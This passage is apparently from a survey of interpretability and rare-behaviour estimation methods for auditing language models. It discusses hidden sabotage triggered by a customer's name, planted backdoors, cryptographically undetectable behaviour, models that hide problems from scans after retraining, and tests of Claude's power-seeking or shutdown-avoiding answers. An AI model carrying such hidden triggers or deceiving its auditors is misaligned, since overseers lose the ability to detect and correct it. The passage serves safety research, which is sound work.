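| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining nearly everything the largest model does on a single token would mean accounting for 286,000 neurons, compared with the about 200 that determine which verb Llama produces.

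inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure depends on what counts as a neuron. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which runs on every token, untouched and out of the count. Including it, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all of these neurons compete on equal terms, the model needs about 12% of them.

Expert neurons may look clean partly because the router sends them similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

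### A Colorado neuron that sometimes responds to tornadoes

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues look at the text that activates it and trace which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later ones it affects. They then group activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others.

One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare Tornado mode. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time but would miss the Tornado mode. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that the neuron is strongly active on one token in 100,000 and that the Tornado mode accounts for one in 10,000 of those activations. A person who read 1,000 of these activations, chosen at random, would have about a 90% chance of seeing only Colorado. In a service that processes a trillion tokens a day, the neuron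 would be strongly active 10 million times a day, and about 1,000 of those activations would involve tornadoes.

A neuron that responds to both Colorado and tornadoes is unlikely to hurt anyone. But a neuron accurately labeled "security flaws" could have a rare mode for a particular customer's name, and its test scores would look just as good. After seeing the tornado mode, an auditor could think of reasons for it, such as the words' shared ending or the fact that Colorado has tornadoes. It would be much harder to predict from the label "Colorado" that this neuron, out of more than a million, also responds to tornadoes.

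Grouping activations by their causes should help, because a Tornado activation would stand out even if it occurred only a few times. At the frequencies above, the mode would occur about ten times in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the size Tigges and colleagues used in one of their tests. A mode that occurred once in a trillion tokens would have a 1% chance of appearing in that corpus.

In another test, an AI model used a neuron's description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. That is good for a short description, but low for detecting something rare. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the 5% error rate applies equally to active and inactive passages. In a million passages, the model would correctly identify 950 of the 1,000 active ones, miss the other 50, and wrongly flag about 50,000 inactive ones.

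In a second test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The neuron's most common modes contribute most to this score, so a description could omit the Tornado mode with almost no effect on the score.

In their third test, an AI model used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token corpus. An auditor could use this method to study inputs that nobody has seen. However, a model given the description "Colorado" will presumably write about Colorado, so it will find the Tornado mode only by accident.

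An auditor could also search without text, by comparing a neuron's input weights with the patterns that earlier neurons add to the residual stream. If a tornado neuron feeds into the Colorado neuron, the two should be aligned, whether or not any text mentions a tornado. But a large model has so many neurons that some will be aligned by chance. A neuron halfway through Llama 3.1 8B has about 230,000 earlier neurons, which write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Among that many random patterns, the best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. A real connection weaker than this would be hard to tell from chance without testing it.

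*NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, and uses a team of AI agents to describe each pattern separately. In three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than single descriptions written in one pass. Separate descriptions should make rare patterns easier to record once somebody has found an example.

The choice of text matters for all of these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of how models work should be judged by its predictions in new situations. It asks Goodfire to report what text it used and to try jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely. The scrambled malware request showed how badly a transcoder can do on unusual text, so these tests are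 sensible. Neurons would still give an exact account of the computation on such a prompt, but their labels might no longer apply.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to many things can still add only one pattern, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) labels neurons by what they contribute to a model's output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include the name.

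Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's pattern keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons in different parts of the model. These findings about outputs are more useful for safety than similar findings about inputs would be, because even if the Tornado mode makes a neuron act at the wrong time, the neuron can still add only its own pattern to the stream.

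But how later layers use that pattern depends on what else is in the stream, and several harmless patterns may add up to something harmful. The 1% figure also comes from a sample of ordinary cases. If 200 neurons matter for a given answer, about two of them might add an unrelated concept, and the auditor would have to check whether either one mattered.

Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. If sabotage works similarly, an auditor might recognise it from several of its neurons, but switching off one or two probably wouldn't stop it.

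Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons for safety work by having an AI agent or a simple search choose those that seemed relevant to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods could. Neurons need no training examples, so they are a reasonable option for harms that nobody has collected examples of.

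Researchers audited fine-tuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They tested models with planted backdoors, emergently misaligned models, and models that had picked up traits from seemingly unrelated training data. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the methods worked from the weights, so they avoided the main obstacle for dictionaries, which depend on the trigger appearing in some text. But the comparison requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared. If a sabotage mechanism formed during the main stage of training, the original would contain it too, and the comparison would not reveal it.

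Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. The developers of these methods weren't trying to create a backdoor, so ordinary safety training may also produce mechanisms that change a model's behaviour only on certain inputs. In this case, however, the developers had chosen which subject the model should forget.

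### Hilton's 0.01%

In October, before the technical papers came out, MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and thought it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal computation that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

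Experiments by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap have weakened Potts's first complaint. The second still partly holds, because the experiments mostly concern single neurons, while a model's behaviour depends on how hundreds of thousands of them interact.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. Cammarata estimated how many neurons have a main job that a person could describe, while Hilton estimated how much of a model's inner workings anyone understands. A person could describe every neuron's main job without understanding how the neurons work together. The summary gives no method for Hilton's estimate, so it is best read as an expert's judgement about the order of magnitude. Even if the true figure were a hundred times as high, researchers would understand at most 1% of the model.

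### Splitting the weights into components

Neurons may not be the best way to divide up a network, since one neuron can take part in several computations and one computation can involve many neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced parameter decomposition, which instead divides the weights into components. Each component assigns a number to every weight in the network, and the components must add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few components to produce its output on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

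The method was tested on toy networks where the right answer was known, including one that represents more features than it has dimensions. It found a separate component for each feature, even though the features overlapped in the network's activations. But it required a lot of computing power and careful tuning.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed a more practical version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). It splits each matrix of weights into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For every input, the method estimates the importance g of each piece, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the piece by

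g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while a piece with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Training pushes the importance values down but penalises any change in the network's output. A piece can therefore count as unimportant only if the output stays the same while that piece and all the other unimportant ones vary at random. This is a more demanding test than switching off one piece at a time.

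If a decomposition's components add up exactly to the original weights, they include every part of any sabotage mechanism. A sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this. But the components may not isolate the mechanism. If its trigger never appears in the text used for the decomposition, its weights will seem unimportant on every input. Nothing in the method then favors grouping those weights into one component, and they may be scattered across many components that do something else.

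An auditor might respond by deleting every part that was unimportant on all available text. This would be a version of running only the part of the network that researchers understand, and it would likewise delete rare skills and rarely used safeguards. The 2025 demonstrations also achieved their completeness guarantee only in networks far smaller than commercial language models.

### Training a model with few connections

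OpenAI has tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few others, and researchers can follow its connections by hand.

They tested the models on simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance above a fixed standard, and replaced the activations of the removed parts with their averages. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. One small circuit detected the opening quotation mark, classified it as single or double, and copied that type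 to the end of the string.

Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers predict failures. One circuit tracked how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model get the nesting depth wrong, and it did. An average score on ordinary code would not have revealed this weakness.

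A zero weight supports a stronger claim than a small one. If two neurons have no connection, neither can directly affect the other on any input, including a secret trigger. In an ordinary network, the auditor has to show that thousands of weak connections never add up to anything important. A sparse network still has indirect routes between neurons, though, and a deep one would have many for the auditor to check.

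The tests of these circuits used averages over particular tasks, so they have the same limits as the tests of the verb circuit. A neuron outside the quotation circuit could still interfere when a certain customer's name appears. Unlike with the verb circuit, though, an auditor can list and examine the few neurons connected to the quotation circuit.

The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need, which Gao and colleagues estimated at 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary model with the same abilities, both in training and in use. They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They have experimented with using a sparse model to help explain an existing ordinary one by linking the two. But the link is a learned approximation, so it brings back the kind of reconstruction error that a list of weights was supposed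 to avoid.

### Claims that hold on every input

Most of the numbers in this debate are averages over a chosen set of text, including the 2.9% rise in loss, the 95% accuracy of neuron descriptions, the faithfulness of the verb circuit and the importance of a component. A rare mechanism could leave all of them unchanged. But facts about the network's structure hold for every input. A neuron can add only multiples of its fixed pattern, a zero weight transmits nothing, and a complete set of components adds up to the original weights.

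An auditor can calculate some limits from such facts without running the model on any text. Many models rescale the residual stream before each MLP layer so that the layer receives a vector of fixed length. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, that length is typically about 64 before some learned adjustments. A simple neuron whose input weights have a length of 1 then cannot have an activation above 64, whatever the user types. If each unit of activation moves the stream by 0.001 in some dangerous direction, the neuron can move it by at most 0.064 in that direction.

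This limit holds even for the Tornado mode of a neuron that everyone believes is about Colorado. But the sum of these limits across neurons is too large to be useful. If all 459,000 neurons in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B had the same limit, together they could move the stream by about 29,000, far more than any sabotage mechanism would need. The neurons could never all reach their limits at once, because they respond to different inputs. To prove a useful limit, the auditor would have to work out how strongly the neurons can act together, and labels for individual neurons don't provide that.

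## Bounding rare behaviour without understanding everything

An auditor may not need to know what every part of a model does if they can prove that the unexplained parts can cause only limited harm, or estimate how likely those parts are to cause it. Either result could cover a sabotage mechanism that nobody has found. A proof holds whatever the unexplained parts do, but an estimate can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong.

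### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations of a small transformer into proven lower bounds on its accuracy. The transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has a single attention layer, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starting points, which on average were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

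They first worked out how the transformer does the task. It gives each number a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is 60 and the next is 57, the 60 gets about 40 times as much weight as the 57. The transformer then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

Each proof includes a program that calculates a number from a transformer's weights. It also includes a mathematical argument that, for any transformer with this design, the number never exceeds that transformer's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular transformer therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

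The simplest program tries all 16.8 million possible inputs. This requires no understanding and gives the model's exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number to the input would make the program take at least 64 times as long.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 5, 20, 60, 12. If the transformer is right on all the related inputs with at most three different numbers, such as 5, 5, 60, 12 and 20, 20, 60, 12, it must also be right on the original. The program then only has to check these simpler inputs. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size.

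| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining two terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for transformers that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods.

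Proofs are also much stricter than tests such as causal scrubbing, in which a rare exception barely affects the average score. A proof has to hold even if the unexplained parts take the most damaging values possible. It also covers inputs nobody has thought of, including secret triggers.

However, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows wrong answers on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and any of those could be sabotage. An auditor would do better to prove a limit on the harmful output itself, but this requires a formal definition of harm, and "sabotaged code" is much harder to define formally than "the largest of four numbers".

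### Why the guarantee gets weaker

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is only approximately true. In the matrix that determines the transformer's attention, the pattern researchers understand is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so ignoring the other patterns makes little difference in practice.

But this matrix is the product of four others, and multiplying them out takes many operations. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid that work by simplifying each of the four separately, which introduced a small error each time. They didn't know how the errors would interact, so they had to assume the worst possible combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

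For example, 10,000 errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. The worst case grows with depth. If we know only that each layer might double the error it receives, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 4 million after 32 layers.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, even by accident, and it is very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. For instance, the digits of π look random, but proving that each digit appears a tenth of the time seemed out of reach.

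### Estimating an output too rare to sample

Even without a proof, researchers can try to estimate how often a model does something. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for doing this when the output is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. These methods require a precise definition of both the input distribution and the event.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random strings of English words or pieces of Python code. The event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution gave the true probabilities. The tokens chosen for the test had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method had only enough computing power for 65,536 runs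 of the model.

Importance sampling makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model produces a certain output only when the input ends with a token that appears there once in a million times. A researcher can draw inputs from an altered distribution in which this token comes last half the time. That is 500,000 times as often as before, so each occurrence counts as only 1/500,000 of an occurrence. If 1,000 draws produce the output 500 times, the estimate is

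(500 / 500,000) / 1,000 = one in a million.

A good altered distribution is hard to find. One of Wu and Hilton's methods estimates how much each token in each position raises the score of the target output, then makes the tokens that raise it more common. It treats each position separately, so it can miss outputs that depend on a combination of tokens. Another method changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with higher scores. The first worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, where combinations probably matter more.

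The alternative is to extrapolate from ordinary inputs without finding one that produces the event. The better of two such methods records the model's final activation on many ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the target token. The result is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

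Both importance sampling methods did better than extrapolation, and the simpler extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve, was barely better than always guessing the same probability. All the methods look somewhat better in these comparisons than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. They made this adjustment because many of the estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle.

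*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. The paper found that importance sampling often estimates zero for the rarest outputs, while recombining activations tends to overestimate.

Another proposed method estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates variations on them and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the population, eight stages reach events with a probability of one in 100 million. The variations come from a statistical model fitted to ordinary activations, so the estimate will be wrong if rare activations don't follow the same pattern.

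When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer transformers and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for sabotage would probably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for an input is sometimes hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that code's probability.

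A sabotage mechanism that checks for a password might resist searches in the same way. The existing extrapolation method could easily miss it too because, like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only recorded activations.

To catch a model that misbehaves only in real use, Wu and Hilton suggest an input distribution broad enough to give every input the model might receive some chance of appearing. The probability of misbehaviour under that distribution would be extremely small. For example, if the trigger is a customer's name that takes up three tokens, and tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 48,000, the name appears at a given position about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. That is 100,000 times as rare as the rarest outputs in their experiments.

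### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Another approach works on commercial models and uses little more than the probabilities they assign to their outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in a single test, but a service that receives 50,000 such queries has a 99% chance of giving at least one harmful answer.

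The researchers therefore estimate, for each test query, the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extrapolate to the most dangerous query in a much larger set. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that for many distributions, −ln p for the most dangerous query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

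| Number of queries | −ln p | Probability for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 20 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries is likely to include one that triggers the behaviour about one time in 12.

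Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using queries another model wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most tests measured the probability that the model would output one fixed harmful sentence, because this can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without repeated sampling. From at most 1,000 queries, they forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

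The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the misaligned answer. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

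In these experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated to sets at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution, while real attackers change their approach when it fails.

A secret trigger is harder for this method to handle, because the forecast relies on danger rising gradually from one query to the next. If a model sabotages code only when a certain name appears, the probabilities for queries without the name don't help predict how the model will behave when the name is present.

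### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate rare behaviour from a model's internal structure. Its approach goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether there is a general method for treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, as mathematicians do informally. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument or heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it is open to revision when someone points out more structure.

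Heuristic arguments are useful for estimating the probability of events too rare to sample. Suppose a model sabotages code only when a particular customer's name appears in a file with an unusual format, and each condition holds for one input in a million. A few million samples are enough to measure how often either condition holds, but if the two are independent, they occur together only once in a trillion inputs. In a heuristic argument, we multiply the two frequencies to get that figure. If this customer always uses the unusual format, though, the true figure is one in a million, and the estimate is a million times too low.

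Heuristic arguments estimate errors instead of assuming the worst case, so they also avoid the build-up of error that weakens proofs. Wu applied a heuristic argument to the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, and the estimates were much closer to its true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

The Alignment Research Center proposes surprise accounting as a way to judge how good an explanation is. It adds the number of things in the explanation that just happened to work out to how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation, with both measured in bits. A lower total means a better explanation.

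ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs "true" on all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each of these results is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit each and 256 bits in total. Suppose someone notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This explanation takes 1 bit to state, and it makes each result less surprising.

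| What the explanation includes | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the two halves of the circuit always output opposite values, so one of them is always true, and so is the final output. For a trained network, ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection, in bits, that training used to produce the network.

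*Competing with sampling* (2025), an account of ARC's research plan, says that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm, rather than a person, would read it and calculate the probability of a catastrophic output. This would avoid having to label millions of features, but people would have to trust the algorithm's estimate without being able to check the reasoning behind it.

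A more basic difficulty is that a heuristic argument leaves out any structure that hasn't been found. If the search for structure misses a sabotage mechanism, the estimate will be falsely reassuring. ARC plans to build the explanation while the model trains, so that the explanation can account for every change training makes to the weights, including any that create a backdoor.

### From 32 parameters to random networks

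In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computing power. It conjectures that this is always possible, given suitable information about how the network came to have those weights.

The Alignment Research Center's results on trained networks show that this is still far off. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks. The models in one group each read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

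The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. Researchers showed from its weights that the possible inputs fall into six regions. The model is always right in four regions, and in the other two it compares the numbers using two coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so it fails only when the numbers are almost the same. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The total surprise was about 40 bits, plausibly as many as training had used, so ARC regards the model as fully understood.

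ARC also thinks it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, it has not managed to understand one with 432 parameters, which is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what 5 of this model's 16 neurons do, and used the idea to design a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons have too many connections to separate in this way, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the 432-parameter model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, even though Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 20 million times as many parameters.

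ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. To keep the calculation manageable, it describes the distribution by its averages, the correlations between neurons, and a limited number of other quantities that measure how far it is from a bell curve.

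On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was about 10 to 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The advantage was greater for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using as much computation as about 5,700 random samples, which would nearly always have included no such events.

Developers could eventually use such estimates in training as well as in audits. Ordinary training cannot discourage a disaster that never occurs during training, but a developer could adjust the weights to lower the disaster's estimated probability.

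The method gets worse as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also relies on random weights, whereas training gives weights a structure that the calculation doesn't account for. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its summary of the work, ARC compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

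ARC then helped set up a public contest to improve these estimates. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a round in June with networks 32 layers deep. In July, one contestant submitted an entry that scored 4.2 times better than random sampling on the public test networks. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) explains that the entry runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs. The entry is therefore a more efficient kind of sampling, and its score does not show whether explanations can work for deep networks.

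Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. If the plan fails, there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

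### Borrowing renormalisation from physics

Physicists have long had ways to ignore small details safely, such as renormalisation. To describe a magnet, they can group neighbouring atoms into blocks, replace each block with a summary, and work out how the summaries interact. They then repeat the process to get coarser and coarser descriptions. Some quantities matter more at each step and others fade away, so physicists can tell which details to drop.

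*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman et al., 2026) proposes doing the same with neural networks. Interpretability researchers already drop details when they use a sparse autoencoder, and the size of its dictionary affects how many. A small dictionary may have one latent for scientists, while a larger one has separate latents for Einstein and Turing. But researchers choose the dictionary's size, and the resulting divisions may not match any that the network itself uses.

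The proposed method would take a network's activations or weights, find the levels of detail at which the network naturally organises information, and measure which features matter at each level. It would then bound how much the discarded details can affect the result, or at least warn when they cannot safely be ignored. The shorter compact proofs failed because nobody could show that small errors stay small, and this method could address that problem.

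This is still a research agenda, and the tools that would provide the guarantees don't exist yet. Greenspan and colleagues point to signs that networks organise information by scale. For example, image generators settle the overall composition before the fine texture. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics, and they leave open which notion of scale is right for a language model.

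Sabotage set off by a trigger would be a severe test of the idea. A single name in a prompt can change everything a model writes afterwards, whereas reversing one atom in a magnet hardly affects the whole. A method that ranked details by their usual influence would discard the circuit that recognises the name, so the limit would have to hold for every input.

### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

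Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. The trainer does this by using cryptography to make the altered model look like an ordinary one. Ordinary training uses no secret key and adjusts the weights only to improve the model's score, so a mechanism that arises this way may well leave traces that an inspector could find. An inspector with a record of the training could also look for when the mechanism formed.

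This is a reason for hope, but it doesn't prove that such mechanisms are always detectable. The result also matters less to a developer who controls the whole training process than to a customer who receives a finished model.

### The largest systems so far

The methods have worked on systems of very different sizes:

| Method | Largest system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | Trained one-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights | Proven accuracy of at least 95.3% without trying every input |
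| Low-probability estimation (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Trained four-layer transformers | Rough estimates for single tokens as rare as one in a billion |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test |
| Complete heuristic explanation (ARC) | Trained network with 32 parameters | Accuracy estimated about as efficiently as by sampling |
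| Estimation without running the network (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues) | Random network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons | More accurate than sampling, especially for rare events |
| Scale-aware interpretability (Greenspan and colleagues) | None yet | Research agenda |

Only forecasting has worked on a commercial model, and it doesn't examine the model's internal computation at all.

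## Safety arguments built on partial coverage

No existing method can identify every mechanism in a commercial model or prove a useful limit on what the model might rarely do. Companies release these models anyway, so they have to argue from incomplete evidence that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's published arguments currently rely mostly on what its models cannot yet do, and only slightly on evidence from inside the models.

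### Amodei's brain scan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the best-known target for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix what they found, and scan it again.

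Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would also bet strongly that a reliable scan for even very advanced AI will exist within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the scan could come too late. Among other measures, he proposed that democracies use chip export controls to gain a lead of a year or two and devote part of that time to interpretability.

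A scan that detects most problems doesn't require complete coverage, so that target could remain feasible even though the Anthropic team has turned away from full understanding. But such a scan would be far from enough to rule out dangerous mechanisms, especially after retraining. Suppose 100 models each contain a dangerous mechanism, and the scan finds 90 of them. Retraining removes the mechanism from 60 of these models but only hides it from the scan in the other 30. All 100 models now pass, but 40 are still dangerous. A pass on the second scan is much weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first, because the developers kept changing the models until the scan found nothing.

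### Nanda's objection

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument is that a deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. In his May 2025 essay, Nanda replied that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He roughly defined high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he did not think any current line of research would achieve it for superintelligent systems.

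Some of Nanda's reasons concern the tools, which miss features and leave errors, but others would remain even with better tools. Researchers have no true account of a large model to check their explanations against, so they can't be sure how much they understand. Models also seem to have a long tail of odd heuristics and half-learned habits alongside cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the cleaner part. If he is right, understanding that part would be worth far more than its share of the model suggests, but he says he can't be sure.

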